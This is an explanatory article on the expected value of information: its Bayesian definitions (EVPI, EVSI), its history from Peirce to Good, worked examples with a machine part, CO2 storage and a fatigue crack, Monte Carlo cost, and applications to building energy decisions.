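# Expected value of information: deciding whether to collect more data, and estimating the answer when each model run is costly

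## A decision, a possible measurement and a slow model

The expected value of information is how much learning something before acting lowers the cost of a decision, averaged over everything the decision maker might learn. Most writers shorten it to value of information, or VoI. It comes from Bayesian decision theory, which expresses uncertainty as probabilities and ranks actions by their average consequences. Engineers use it to plan the inspection and monitoring of structures, geoscientists to decide whether a seismic survey is worth its price, and health economists to judge whether a new treatment needs another trial before a health service pays for it. In each case, someone facing a decision under uncertainty must first decide whether to pay to reduce that uncertainty, without knowing what the result will be.

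For a small problem, the calculation can be done by hand. It becomes hard when the analyst must predict the consequences of an action with a computer model that takes minutes or hours to run for each set of assumptions. The analyst then has to find the best action for each of many possible measurement results, and each result requires more computing.

### The parts of a decision

In *Applied Statistical Decision Theory*, Raiffa and Schlaifer (1961) list what the decision maker must supply before any analysis can start: the acts to choose between, the possible states of the world, the available experiments, their possible outcomes, a utility for every combination of these, and probabilities for the states and outcomes. They do not assume that the list of acts is complete, because in their view the decision maker first narrows the field by intuition to a few reasonable contenders and uses the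 mathematics only to choose among those.

A small example has all of these elements except the experiment. A machine contains a part that is weak with probability 0.1. A weak part will fail in service, at a cost of 100, and a sound one will not. The owner can leave the part alone or repair it now for 20, which removes the risk of failure whatever the part's condition.

| Action | Cost if the part is sound (probability 0.9) | Cost if the part is weak (probability 0.1) | Expected cost |
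|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 100 | 10 |
| Repair | 20 | 20 | 20 |

The expected cost of an action is its cost in each state, multiplied by the probability of that state and summed over the states. For doing nothing, the sum is 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 100 = 10. Each owner pays either 0 or 100, and 10 is the average over a large number of such machines. The prior-optimal action is the one with the lowest expected cost on present knowledge, which here is to do nothing. Statisticians also call it the Bayes action, the term used in *The Value of Information in Retrospect* (2018).

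Engineers meet this problem when they assess an existing structure. Straub, Ehre and Papaioannou (2021), in *Decision-theoretic reliability sensitivity*, reduce it to a threshold on the probability of failure. The expected cost of doing nothing is the probability of failure times the cost of failure, while replacement has a fixed cost, so doing nothing is best as long as the probability of failure is at most the replacement cost divided by the failure cost. For the machine part, that ratio is 20/100, or 0.2, and the probability of failure is 0.1, so the better choice is to leave it in place. The rule treats a replaced structure's chance of failing as negligible. Straub and colleagues concede that it is not really negligible, though they expect it to be much lower than before.

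Many owners would repair anyway, because they prefer a certain loss of 20 to a one-in-ten chance of losing 100. Expected cost does not reflect that preference unless the cost table already includes it. Analyses usually assume risk neutrality, which Fenwick, Steuten and colleagues (2020) explain in *Value of Information Analysis for Research Decisions* means that the decision maker takes the option with the best expected payoff, however uncertain that payoff is. If a loss of 100 would ruin the owner, the remedy is to replace money with utilities that give ruin more weight than its monetary cost. Raiffa and Schlaifer work with utilities from the outset for this reason.

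Health economists write the same problem with the sign reversed. *A guide to value of information methods for prioritising research* (Jackson, Johnson and colleagues, 2021) defines the net benefit of a policy as the health it produces, times the amount the payer will spend per unit of health, minus the policy's cost. The best policy has the highest expected net benefit. Multiplying every entry by minus one turns net benefit into a cost to be minimised and changes nothing else. The machine part problem is stated in costs, so lower is better.

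The owner does better on average by doing nothing, but one time in ten this leads to a bill of 100 that a repair for 20 would have prevented. Suppose a laboratory offers to test the part before the owner decides. Is the test worth buying?

### What a test does to the probabilities

A test can only help by changing what the owner believes about the part. The probability before the test, 0.1 for the machine part, is the prior. The probability after seeing a result is the posterior. The link between them is the likelihood, which is the probability of getting that particular result if a given state is the true one. It describes the quality of the test: a good test gives very different results for weak and for sound parts, and a useless one gives the same results for both. Bayes' rule combines the three. For a state x and a result y,

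p(x | y) = p(x) × p(y | x) / p(y)

where p(x) is the prior, p(y | x) the likelihood and p(x | y) the posterior. The divisor p(y) is the overall probability of the result, summed over all the states that could have produced it, and it makes the posterior probabilities add up to one.

Eidsvik's course slides, *Value of Information in the Earth Sciences*, give the example of a company that plans to inject carbon dioxide into an underground formation that leaks with probability 0.3. Injection costs 30, or 90 if the formation leaks and the company has to pay a fine. Suspending the project costs 80 in tax. The expected cost of injecting is 0.7 × 30 + 0.3 × 90 = 48, so injecting is the better choice without a survey. A geophysical survey would give a positive reading for 90 per cent of leaking formations and 5 per cent of sealed ones.

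A positive reading can come from a leaking formation, with probability 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27, or from a sealed one, with probability 0.7 × 0.05 = 0.035, for a total of 0.305. The posterior probability of a leak after a positive reading is 0.27/0.305, about 0.89. After a negative reading it is 0.03/0.695, about 0.04. This differs from the 10 per cent of leaking formations that the survey misses. A positive reading raises the expected cost of injecting to about 83, and the company does better to suspend. A negative reading lowers it to about 33, and the company injects as planned. The survey is useful because a positive reading reverses the decision. If a positive reading had raised the probability of a leak only to 0.5, the expected cost of injecting would still have been below 80, and the company would have injected whatever the survey showed.

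All of this depends on the prior, so it matters where the prior comes from. Raiffa and Schlaifer describe several sources. Long records of similar cases may fix the probabilities so firmly that any two reasonable people would agree on them. Without such records, the decision maker has to rely on judgment. Fenwick and colleagues warn against leaving a quantity out of the uncertainty analysis because there is little evidence about it. Giving it a single fixed value amounts to claiming certainty about something poorly known, and the calculated value of studying it will then be zero. They recommend using a wide distribution instead, elicited from experts if necessary.

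### Models, runs and averages

In the machine part example, we already knew the probability of failure. Usually someone has to calculate it with a computer model, which computes an outcome from a list of inputs and an action. A model run is one evaluation of the model for one set of inputs.

*The Last Expectation* (Friedli, Papaioannou and Straub, 2026) uses a model of a growing fatigue crack. Its inputs, all uncertain, are the initial crack size, the stress range in each load cycle and two material constants. Its output is the crack size after a given number of cycles, and the component fails if the crack exceeds 50 mm after 800,000 cycles. Failure costs 1,000,000. In one version of the problem, maintenance that removes the risk costs 10,000.

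Running the model once with every input at its mean would be quick, but it would give the wrong expected cost. In that run the crack grows from 1 mm to about 1.05 mm, the component is in no danger and the expected cost appears to be zero. Failures come from unusual combinations of inputs, such as a large initial crack under high stress, which a single run at the mean leaves out. Fenwick and colleagues make the general point for health models that when outcomes do not respond in proportion to inputs, the outcome at the average input differs from the average outcome, and the decision needs the average outcome.

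Monte Carlo averaging estimates the expected cost. The analyst draws a random value for every input from its prior distribution, runs the model, records the cost, repeats this many times, and takes the mean of the recorded costs. Friedli and colleagues drew a million sets of inputs for the crack and found a failure probability of about 0.0092, which gives an expected cost of 9,217 for doing nothing. Maintenance has an expected cost of 10,000, so doing nothing is the prior-optimal action by a small margin.

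The error of a Monte Carlo average shrinks with the square root of the number of runs, so halving it takes four times as many. For the machine part, simulating 100 parts would estimate the expected cost of 10 with a standard error of 3, and simulating 10,000 would reduce the standard error to 0.3. Rare failures are harder to estimate because 100 runs of the crack model have about a 40 per cent chance of producing no failure, in which case the estimated cost of doing nothing is zero. To reduce the standard error to half the gap between 9,217 and 10,000, the analyst needs about 60,000 runs. This is easy for the crack model, which uses a short formula for the crack's size, but if each run took an hour, 60,000 runs would take one computer nearly seven years.

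Many practical models are slow. In Eidsvik's petroleum example, each run simulates the flow of oil and water through one possible version of a reservoir, with its own rock types and porosity, and the analysis uses 1,000 versions. Health models range from simple decision trees to microsimulations, which follow individual patients, and *Computing the Expected Value of Sample Information Efficiently* (2019) lists both among the usual forms.

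One way to avoid running a slow model thousands of times is to build a surrogate model. The analyst runs the slow model a limited number of times, fits a fast statistical approximation to the results, and uses the approximation for the thousands of evaluations the averaging needs. The most common choice is a Gaussian process (engineers often call this Kriging), which gives a prediction at each untried input and a measure of its uncertainty. *Value of Information Analysis via Active Learning and Knowledge Sharing* (2020) applies surrogates to a truss bridge, where the decision involves a possible load test and each evaluation of the structural model takes a lot of computing. A surrogate saves computing only if it needs far fewer runs of the slow model than the averaging would, and it introduces error, since the best action under the approximation may not be the best under the model.

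### Two kinds of expense

Writers use the word "expensive" for two unrelated things. One is the price of collecting data, such as a laboratory's fee or the cost of a seismic survey or clinical trial. Fenwick and colleagues divide the cost of a trial into fixed costs such as salaries, a further cost for each participant, and the health lost by participants who receive the inferior treatment during the trial. Raiffa and Schlaifer give an industrial example, in which an inspector destroys items from a batch to test them, so the cost of sampling includes the manufacturing cost of every good item lost. This price is part of the decision itself, so the owner of the machine part should buy the test only if it lowers the expected cost of the decision by more than the laboratory charges.

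The analyst also needs computing time to find out what the data would be worth. Because the measurement hasn't been taken yet, the analyst has to consider each result it might give, update the probabilities by Bayes' rule, find the best action for that result, and average over all the results. Each of these steps, even the update, can require runs of the slow model. In the crack problem, the measurement is the size of the crack after 100,000 cycles. To find the likelihood of a reading, the analyst has to run the crack model to that point and compare its output with the reading. The calculation therefore uses the same model both to predict the measurement and to predict failure.

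The price of a measurement doesn't determine how long it takes to estimate its value. A formula may give the value of an expensive load test on a bridge in a millisecond, while a cheap sensor reading may need weeks of simulation. Straub and colleagues therefore count effort as the number of additional model runs needed after the analyst has calculated the failure probability. When the choice is between leaving a structure alone and replacing it, they can estimate the value of learning one input exactly without any additional runs, by reusing the failures from the first calculation.

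The word "sample" also has two meanings, which adds to the confusion. The "expected value of sample information" is the worth of a particular imperfect study, and the sample is the real patients or specimens in that study. A Monte Carlo sample consists of random numbers. Enlarging the study's sample makes the study more informative and more expensive, while enlarging the Monte Carlo sample only makes the estimate of the study's worth more precise.

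## How the value of a measurement was defined, 1879–1967

Charles Sanders Peirce, an American philosopher who also worked as a scientist measuring gravity, set out a theory of what research is worth in his "Note on the Theory of the Economy of Research" (1879). *Charles Sanders Peirce's economy of research* (Wible, 1994) describes the note as an economic model for choosing between research projects, with graphs and a ratio of marginal utilities. The ratio compares the extra benefit of a little more work on each project, for example another week on one or another week on the other. For Peirce, the benefit was a smaller error in a measured quantity.

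In *Economy of Research*, Peirce measures the value of an investigation by how much money it is worth spending on it. More complete and precise knowledge is worth more, but he considers it clear that its value rises ever more slowly while its cost rises ever faster. Some subjects may therefore not be worth investigating at all.

Peirce's starting point was that a smaller error is useful. The owner of the machine part benefits only if the laboratory's test leads to a cheaper choice between repairing the part and leaving it alone. Valuing the test this way required connecting knowledge to action.

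### Ramsey's curve

Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge mathematician and philosopher who died in January 1930, made that connection in a short note he never published. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) recounts that the philosopher Brian Skyrms found the note among Ramsey's papers in 1986. A journal published it in 1990 as *Weight or the Value of Knowledge*. The word "weight" alludes to John Maynard Keynes, who asked in 1921 whether people should prefer a probability that rests on more evidence to an equal one that rests on less, and found the question perplexing.

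Ramsey considers a proposition that matters to the decision maker, such as "this part is weak", and calls its probability p. The expected payoff of any fixed action is a straight line in p. A sensible decision maker takes the best action at each p, so their expected payoff follows whichever line is highest, which forms a curve that bends upwards. Suppose the decision maker can find out whether another proposition, K, is true. The answer changes p to r if K is true and to s if it is false, and the average of r and s, weighted by the probability of each answer, is p. The expected payoff after finding out is the same weighted average of the curve's heights at r and s. This is the height at p of the straight line joining those two points on the curve, and because the curve bends upwards, it lies on or above the curve. The vertical gap at p is the value of finding out about K.

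The machine part problem is stated in costs, so its graph is upside down compared with a graph of payoffs. For p up to 0.2, the owner leaves the part alone, at an expected cost of 100p. Above 0.2, the owner repairs it for 20. The lowest achievable expected cost therefore rises from 0 to 20 as p goes from 0 to 0.2, then stays flat. At the prior of 0.1, it is 10.

Suppose the laboratory's test gives a positive result for 90 per cent of weak parts and 10 per cent of sound ones. Weak and sound parts each contribute 0.09 to the probability of a positive result (0.1 × 0.9 and 0.9 × 0.1), so the total is 0.18 and half of all positive results come from weak parts. The table also gives figures for a much poorer test, which detects 60 per cent of weak parts and raises a false alarm for 40 per cent of sound ones.

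| Test | Result | Probability of the result | Probability that the part is weak | Best action | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90%/10% | Positive | 0.18 | 0.50 | Repair | 20 |
| 90%/10% | Negative | 0.82 | 0.012 | Do nothing | 1.2 |
| 60%/40% | Positive | 0.42 | 0.143 | Do nothing | 14.3 |
| 60%/40% | Negative | 0.58 | 0.069 | Do nothing | 6.9 |

With the better test, the owner's expected cost is 0.18 × 20 + 0.82 × 1.2 = 4.6. With no test it is 10, so the better test is worth 5.4. With the poorer test, the expected cost is 0.42 × 14.3 + 0.58 × 6.9 = 10, the same as with no test, so it is worth nothing. A positive result from it raises the probability that the part is weak only to 0.143, and the owner would leave the part alone at any probability below 0.2.

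Ramsey concluded that the gain must be positive unless K is irrelevant to the proposition. This followed because he let the decision maker adjust an action by any small amount, so every change in belief changes the action slightly and the curve bends everywhere. The owner has only two actions, so the cost curve consists of two straight pieces. Both results of the poorer test fall on the same piece, so that test brings no gain.

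Detecting a weak part saves the owner 80, because a repair for 20 replaces a failure for 100, and this happens with probability 0.1 times the detection rate. A false alarm wastes 20, with probability 0.9 times the false-alarm rate. For any test of this kind, the owner's average gain from obeying it is therefore 8 times the detection rate minus 18 times the false-alarm rate. This is 7.2 − 1.8 = 5.4 for the 90%/10% test and 4.8 − 7.2 = −2.4 for the 60%/40% test. The value of the 60%/40% test is zero, because the owner can ignore it and lose nothing.

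If the laboratory repeats the poorer test with independent errors, two positive results bring the probability of a weak part to exactly 0.2, where the two actions cost the same, so two tests are still worth nothing. Three positive results bring it to 0.27, and the owner repairs. The three tests together are worth 0.58, although each alone is worth nothing. Peirce's rule that value rises more and more slowly fails here because the first two tests give the owner no reason to change the decision.

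Janina Hosiasson, a Polish logician, published a related argument in January 1931, shortly after spending a year in Cambridge. In Torsell's reconstruction, her paper "Why do We Prefer Probabilities Relative to Many Data?" compares two people who bet repeatedly on the same kind of event, one of whom receives a closer description of each case before betting. Torsell illustrates this with a bag of coins. Red coins make up 40 per cent of the bag and land heads with probability 0.8, while the rest are blue and land heads with probability 0.3, so the average over the bag is 0.5. Someone who bets 1 at even money without seeing the coin's colour expects to gain nothing. Someone who sees the colour bets on heads for red coins, expecting to gain 0.6, and on tails for blue ones, expecting to gain 0.4, which averages 0.48 per toss.

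Hosiasson proved that a better-informed bettor expects to do at least as well as a less-informed one, whatever bets are offered. Her argument covers only this repeated betting problem. She also assumed that some of the probabilities match actual frequencies, which Torsell finds puzzling because her inequality does not need that assumption.

### EVPI and EVSI

In the 1950s statisticians working on the design of experiments came to the same problem. Grundy, Rees and Healy (1954), in *Decision between Two Alternatives*, asked how many experiments to run before choosing between two options. Grundy, Healy and Rees (1956), in *Economic choice of the amount of experimentation*, treated the size of an experiment as an economic choice. To choose a size this way, one has to know beforehand what an experiment of each size would be worth.

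In *Probability and Statistics for Business Decisions* (1959), Robert Schlaifer of the Harvard Business School described a general way to value a measurement. Two years later, Raiffa and Schlaifer worked out the mathematics and gave the quantities the names that most fields still use. They distinguished terminal analysis from preposterior analysis. Terminal analysis is the choice of an action once the data are in, using only the result that occurred. Preposterior analysis is the evaluation of an experiment before it is run. For each possible result, the analyst finds the action that would then be best, and then averages the expected payoffs of those actions over the probabilities of the results.

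The established method of the time was to compare complete strategies, each of which fixes in advance what to do after every possible result. Raiffa and Schlaifer prove that considering the results one at a time leads to the same course of action. They prefer this approach because someone who already has the data can then ignore results that did not occur.

Write c(a, x) for the cost of action a when the true state is x, and y for the result of the measurement. E stands for an average over whatever is uncertain, and min over a for the choice of the cheapest action. The two definitions are:

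EVPI = min over a of E[c(a, x)] − E[min over a of c(a, x)]

EVSI = min over a of E[c(a, x)] − E[min over a of E[c(a, x) | y]]

The expected value of perfect information (EVPI) and the expected value of sample information (EVSI) are both measured from the minimum expected cost now, which is 10 for the machine part. EVPI is this minimum minus the average cost when the decision maker learns x exactly and then acts. EVSI is this minimum minus the average cost when the decision maker learns only y and then acts. For EVSI, the inner average is over what remains uncertain after a given result, and the outer average is over the possible results.

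The value comes entirely from the order of averaging and choosing. On present knowledge, the owner first averages the cost of each action over the possible states and then chooses one action for all machines. With information, the owner can choose a different action for each result, and the average over the results comes last. If the part is sound, a fully informed owner does nothing and pays 0, and if it is weak, the owner repairs it for 20. The average is 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 20 = 2, so

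EVPI = 10 − 0.1 × 20 = 8

EVSI = 10 − 4.6 = 5.4 for the 90%/10% test

EVSI = 10 − 10 = 0 for the 60%/40% test.

No test can be worth more than 8 to this owner, so even a perfectly accurate one is not worth buying from a laboratory that charges 9.

Raiffa and Schlaifer also derive the EVPI from what they call opportunity loss, the difference between the payoff of the action taken and the payoff of the best action for the true state. Doing nothing has no opportunity loss if the part is sound, but if the part is weak it costs 100 where a repair would have cost 20, a loss of 80. The expected opportunity loss of doing nothing is therefore 0.1 × 80 = 8, the same as the EVPI. In every decision problem of this kind, the EVPI equals the expected opportunity loss of the best action available without further information.

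They also assign a value to each single result. A positive result from the 90%/10% test is worth 30, because the owner spends 20 instead of leaving alone a part with an expected failure cost of 50. A negative result is worth 0, because it doesn't change what the owner does. The EVSI is the average of these values weighted by probability, 0.18 × 30 = 5.4.

The definitions separate the cost of the measurement from the cost of the action. For this, Raiffa and Schlaifer require that the two costs be measurable in a common unit and that the decision maker's utility be proportional to that unit over the range in question. The unit need not be money. In one of their examples, the director of a clinic is considering giving up a new drug because its estimated cure rate is below that of the old one. If the director is wrong and the decision affects N future patients, the number of cures lost is N times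 the difference between the true rates. Averaging that loss over the director's uncertainty gives the EVPI in patients cured, so the cost of a further trial must also be expressed in patients. Colton (1963), in *A Model for Selecting One of Two Medical Treatments*, built a clinical-trial model on this basis, in which the only cost is the consequence of giving a patient the inferior treatment.

### A formula for two actions and normal data

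The machine part has two states and the test has two results, so the calculation fits in a small table. Most measurements, though, can give any number on a continuous scale. Raiffa and Schlaifer found that the averages can still be calculated exactly in one common case, where there are two actions and the payoff of each is a straight-line function of one unknown quantity.

One of their examples concerns a manufacturer who could buy equipment to treat raw material before processing, which would probably raise the yield of each batch. Suppose the total gain from buying it, after paying for the equipment, is normally distributed with mean $1,000 and standard deviation $2,000. Not buying gives a gain of 0. Buying is the best choice on present knowledge, though there is a 31 per cent chance that the equipment loses money. Before deciding, the manufacturer can run four trial batches, each of which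 measures the total gain with a normally distributed error of standard deviation $4,000.

The average of four batches has an error variance of 16/4 = 4, equal to the prior variance of 2² = 4. The prior and the data therefore have equal weight, and the posterior mean is halfway between the prior mean of 1 and the trial average. The posterior variance is 2. Since the payoff is linear in the gain, the manufacturer needs only the posterior mean to decide, and buys the equipment if that mean is above 0, which happens when the trial average is above −1.

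Before the trial, the posterior mean is uncertain. Its average is 1, the prior mean, because the manufacturer can't expect in advance that the data will move the estimate in a particular direction. Its variance equals the prior variance minus the posterior variance, here 4 − 2 = 2, so the standard deviation is about 1.41. Raiffa and Schlaifer call this distribution the prior distribution of the posterior mean or, jokingly, the "preposterous distribution".

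The trial changes the decision only when the posterior mean M comes out below 0, and it then saves the manufacturer an expected loss of −M. The EVSI is the average of this saving over all the values that M could take, counting it as 0 when M is positive. In general, let m be the prior mean gain and s the standard deviation of the posterior mean, and let u = |m|/s, which is the distance from the prior mean to the point where the decision changes, measured in units of s. Then

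EVSI = s × [φ(u) − u(1 − Φ(u))]

where φ is the standard normal density and Φ(u) the probability that a standard normal quantity is below u. The expression in brackets is the unit normal loss function. It is the average amount by which a standard normal quantity Z exceeds u, counting zero when it doesn't. To derive it, integrate (z − u)φ(z) from u to infinity. The integral of zφ(z) over that range is φ(u), and the integral of uφ(z) is u(1 − Φ(u)). A normal distribution is symmetrical, so the same formula holds whether the prior favours buying or not buying.

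For the four trial batches, u = 1/1.41 = 0.71, and the loss function is 0.311 − 0.71 × 0.240 = 0.141. Multiplying by 1.41 gives an EVSI of about 0.20, or 200 dollars. The EVPI calculation replaces s with the prior standard deviation of 2, since perfect information would move the estimate all the way to the true gain. Then u = 0.5, the loss function is 0.198, and the EVPI is about 0.40. Raiffa and Schlaifer point out that EVPI and EVSI share a formula in every problem with straight-line payoffs. The only difference is that EVPI averages over the unknown quantity, while EVSI averages over its posterior mean.

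| Number of trial batches | Standard deviation of the posterior mean | Value of the trial |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.89 | 0.06 |
| 2 | 1.15 | 0.12 |
| 4 | 1.41 | 0.20 |
| 16 | 1.79 | 0.32 |
| 64 | 1.94 | 0.37 |
| Perfect information | 2.00 | 0.40 |

After the second batch, each further batch adds less than the one before, as Peirce expected, and going from 16 batches to 64 adds only 0.05. The second batch is worth slightly more than the first (0.064 against 0.059) because one noisy batch seldom moves the estimate far enough to reverse the decision. The same effect, in a stronger form, made the single 60%/40% test worthless.

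If the prior mean gain were 4 instead of 1, one batch would be worth less than a millionth, and even perfect information would be worth only 0.017. The standard deviation of the gain would still be 2, but the manufacturer would almost never regret buying.

With more than two actions, there is a similar term for each point at which the best action changes. Raiffa and Schlaifer give the example of a batch of 1,000 manufactured pieces with an unknown fraction of defectives. The plant can send the batch straight to assembly, screen every piece, or put the batch through a tumbling machine, which removes a fifth of the defectives, before doing either. Sending it straight to assembly is cheapest when fewer than about 3.3 per cent of the pieces are defective, screening is cheapest from there to 12.5 per cent, and tumbling and then screening is cheapest above that. Tumbling without screening is never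 the cheapest, so they discard it. They then add up a loss term at 3.3 per cent and another at 12.5 per cent. A fraction must lie between 0 and 1, so it can't have a normal distribution. They use a beta distribution instead and take its loss terms from published tables.

With tables like these, an analyst in 1961 could value an experiment by hand in a few minutes. The formula depends on straight-line payoffs, and Raiffa and Schlaifer were convinced that payoffs are exactly or nearly straight lines in a great number of problems. The fatigue crack in the previous section is an exception, because the cost jumps as soon as the crack passes the failure size.

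### Why free information cannot hurt on average

None of the tests and trials above had a negative value. The British statistician I. J. Good gave the best-known proof that this must be so in a three-page note, "On the Principle of Total Evidence" (1967). He was answering the philosopher A. J. Ayer, who had raised a difficulty for the view that probability is a logical relation between a hypothesis and some evidence. In Ayer's example, as Torsell retells it, a horse has one probability of winning relative to the fact that the champion jockey will ride it, and another relative to everything the bettor knows. Both are correct on the logical view, so Ayer asked why the bettor should use the one based on more evidence.

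Good's answer is that using more evidence leads to better decisions on average. In terms of costs, the proof goes as follows. Let a₀ be the prior-optimal action, and let y run over the possible results of an observation that costs nothing. By the rules of probability, today's probability of each state is the average of its posterior probabilities, weighted by how likely each result is. The expected cost of a₀ today is therefore the average of its expected costs after each result:

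E[c(a₀, x)] = Σ p(y) × E[c(a₀, x) | y], summed over all results y.

After any particular result, the decision maker can still choose a₀, but may find something cheaper. So for every y,

min over a of E[c(a, x) | y] ≤ E[c(a₀, x) | y].

Multiplying both sides by p(y) and summing over all results gives the expected cost of observing first and then acting on the left, and the expected cost of a₀ today on the right. The latter is the lowest expected cost available without the observation. The EVSI is the right side minus the left, so it is never negative. It is zero exactly when a₀ is still among the best actions after every result that can occur.

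Ahmed and Salow, in *Don't Look Now*, compare this with taxation. A government can impose one tax regime on the whole United States, or choose for each State the regime that gives it the highest income. Total income can't be lower under the tailored scheme, because no State does worse than under the single regime. The States correspond to the possible results of the observation, and the single regime to acting without looking.

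By the same reasoning, the EVSI of any measurement is at most the value of perfect information. After any result y, a decision maker who also learned x exactly could choose the cheapest action for each x, which on average costs no more than choosing one action for all the values of x that y leaves open. This is why the EVSI for the machine part, 5.4, is less than the value of perfect information, 8.

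The theorem is about averages. Of every 100 owners who use the 90%/10% test, about nine will pay 20 to repair a sound part because of a false alarm, and would have been better off without the test. About one will get a negative result for a weak part and pay 100, just as without the test. The other nine owners of weak parts save 80 each, which more than makes up for the false alarms.

Good needed several assumptions, and Ahmed and Salow spell out most of them. The decision maker maximises expected utility, updates probabilities by Bayes' rule, and knows beforehand that they will do both. The observation is free in every sense, including time and lost opportunities, and making it doesn't affect the events on which the outcome depends. Exactly one of the possible results occurs, and the decision maker knows which. The proof also needs the original actions to remain available after the observation.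 Ahmed and Salow argue that someone who glances at a clock without numerals may not learn one of a set of mutually exclusive results, and Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, denies that Good's conclusion is true in general. The assumptions are easy to accept for a laboratory test that comes back positive or negative.

Others had proved the result before Good. Ramsey's curve proves it for a single proposition and a yes-or-no observation, and L. J. Savage, whose theory of rational choice Good used, included a proof in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954). Good acknowledged Raiffa and Schlaifer, and a textbook by the statistician Dennis Lindley that contained part of the argument. Torsell reports that Good thought his main contribution was to link rational choice to the philosopher Rudolf Carnap's principle that people should use all their available evidence when they calculate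 probabilities. Strictly, the theorem is about collecting new evidence, whereas Carnap's principle is about using evidence one already has. Good replied that consulting one's own records is also an observation, and usually a nearly free one.

### Information measured without a decision

Lindley had taken a different approach to the value of experiments in "On a Measure of the Information Provided by an Experiment" (1956). He measured an experiment by how much it is expected to reduce the experimenter's uncertainty, and he measured uncertainty by entropy, which Claude Shannon had introduced in the theory of communication. For a quantity with a list of possible states, the entropy is

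H = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

in units of bits. It is 0 when one state is certain, and for two states it reaches its maximum of 1 bit when each has probability 0.5. Lindley's measure is the entropy now, minus the average entropy after the experiment. Like the EVSI, it is never negative. It does not involve actions or costs.

The probability that the machine part is weak is 0.1, which gives an entropy of 0.469 bits. The 90%/10% test is expected to reduce this by 0.211 bits. The 60%/40% test is expected to reduce it by about 0.01 bits, although the owner would gain nothing from that test.

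The two measures can also rank tests in opposite orders. A test that detects only 60 per cent of weak parts but never raises a false alarm reduces the entropy by 0.230 bits, so it is better than the 90%/10% test by Lindley's measure. For the owner, however, it is worth 8 × 0.6 = 4.8, less than the 5.4 of the 90%/10% test. Entropy does not take into account that missing a weak part costs the owner four times as much as repairing a sound one.

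The disagreement is greatest for a single result. A positive result from the 90%/10% test raises the probability that the part is weak from 0.1 to 0.5, which raises the entropy from 0.469 bits to its maximum of 1 bit, so the owner is less sure of the part's condition than before. Yet this is the test's only result with any value to the owner, because it leads to a repair that saves 30 on average.

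Lindley's measure suits an experimenter who has no particular decision in view, or whose results will be used by many people facing different decisions. It can also be interpreted as a value of information. Suppose the experimenter must announce a probability for each state, and the penalty is minus the logarithm of the probability announced for the true state. Announcing the probabilities they actually believe minimizes the expected penalty, which then equals the entropy, and the EVSI of an experiment in this problem is Lindley's measure. Entropy reduction therefore gives the right value for this problem, but not for the owner's, which has different costs.

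Ronald Howard, an American engineer and one of the founders of decision analysis, objected in "Information Value Theory" (1966) to measuring information by the probabilities of outcomes alone. He argued that a theory must also consider the consequences of those outcomes to describe how much uncertainty matters to a decision maker. His example is a company bidding for a contract that goes to the lowest bidder. The company knows neither what the work will cost nor the lowest bid its competitors will make, and Howard asks what it should pay a clairvoyant to reveal either one.

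Suppose the cost of the work is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, in millions of dollars, and the lowest competing bid anywhere between 0 and 2, independently of the cost. Without help, the company should bid 1.25. It then wins with probability 0.375 and makes an average profit of 0.75 when it wins, so the expected profit is 0.281. If the clairvoyant reveals the lowest competing bid, the company can bid just below it whenever it is above the expected cost of 0.5, and the expected profit doubles to 0.562. If the clairvoyant reveals the company's own cost instead, the best bid is between 1 and 1.5, depending on the cost, but the expected profit rises only to 0.292.

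Knowing the competing bid is therefore worth 0.281, about 27 times as much as knowing the cost, which is worth about 0.010. Later writers call the value of learning one of several uncertain quantities exactly its expected value of partial perfect information (EVPPI). If the clairvoyant reveals both quantities, the company bids just below its competitors whenever that price covers its true cost and otherwise stays out, and its expected profit is 0.583. Knowing both is worth 0.302, slightly more than the sum of the two separate values, 0.292, so EVPPIs cannot simply be added together.

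## Weighing the value against the cost of collecting the data, 1951–2026

The 90%/10% test lowers the machine owner's expected cost from 10 to 4.6 before the laboratory's fee, so its value is 5.4. At a price of 3, the owner pays 7.6 on average, 2.4 less than with no test. At a price of 6, the owner pays 10.6 on average and does better to skip the test and leave the part alone, even though the price is below the EVPI of 8. The net value of information is the value minus the price, here 2.4 and −0.6. Health economists call it the expected net benefit of sampling. Collecting data is worthwhile if the net value is above zero, whether the data come from a laboratory test, a load test on a bridge or a clinical trial.

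When several tests are on offer, the owner should choose the one with the largest net value, even if another test is more valuable before its price is subtracted. Suppose another laboratory charges 2 for the test that detects 60 per cent of weak parts and never raises a false alarm. That test's value is only 4.8, but its net value is 2.8, compared with 2.4 for the first laboratory's test. The same rule determines how large a study should be. If each trial batch costs the manufacturer with the new equipment $10, the best number of batches is nine, which are worth about $280 and cost $90. Sixteen batches would be worth about $320 but cost $160.

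### Three decisions about buildings

*Rationalising data collection for supporting decision making in building energy systems* (Langtry, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) applies the rule to three choices that building managers face. The simplest is how often to service 30 heat pumps in a research building at the University of Cambridge. Each maintenance visit costs £18,000 and improves the pumps' efficiency, but the manager does not know how fast efficiency declines, or what next year's heating load and electricity price will be. Given what the manager knows now, two visits a year are best, at an expected cost of £1,876,300. Perfect knowledge would save only £1,660 a year, because two visits would still be best in slightly over half of all cases.

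Langtry and colleagues recommend an electricity meter, which costs about £70 a year and has a net value of £1,590. This value is an upper limit because it is calculated as if the meter revealed everything, including next year's electricity price. The recommendation is still safe, because the meter pays for itself if it delivers about 4 per cent of the value of perfect information. But the saving is small, at about 0.09 per cent of the yearly cost (the paper gives 0.06 per cent).

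The ventilation example concerns an office for up to 100 people. Increasing the air changes per hour uses more electricity but reduces infections and sick leave. If the manager does not know how many people will come in, the best fixed setting costs £138 a day. Knowing the occupancy each day would reduce this to £117, so perfect occupancy data are worth £21 a day. Langtry and colleagues put the saving over 20 years at up to £850,000, but £21 a day for 20 years comes to about £153,000. Their figure is close to the entire £117 daily cost added up over 20 years. A manager relying on it would accept a £300,000 quote for a monitoring system, but should refuse because the system would cost about twice what the data are worth.

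Only the last example values imperfect measurements. A designer must choose how deep to drill 12 boreholes for a ground-source heat pump that will heat ten flats for 50 years. Drilling each borehole costs £70 a metre, and the best depth depends on how well the ground conducts heat. The designer's prior for the conductivity has a mean of 1.94 and a standard deviation of 0.31 watts per metre per kelvin. Four tests are available. The last column of the table is calculated from the stated errors, which the paper treats as two standard deviations.

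| Test | Stated error | Cost | Share of the prior variance it removes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermal probe on site | 25% | £187 | 62% |
| Thermal probe in a laboratory | 17% | £1,800 | 78% |
| Thermal response test | 10% | £5,000 | 91% |
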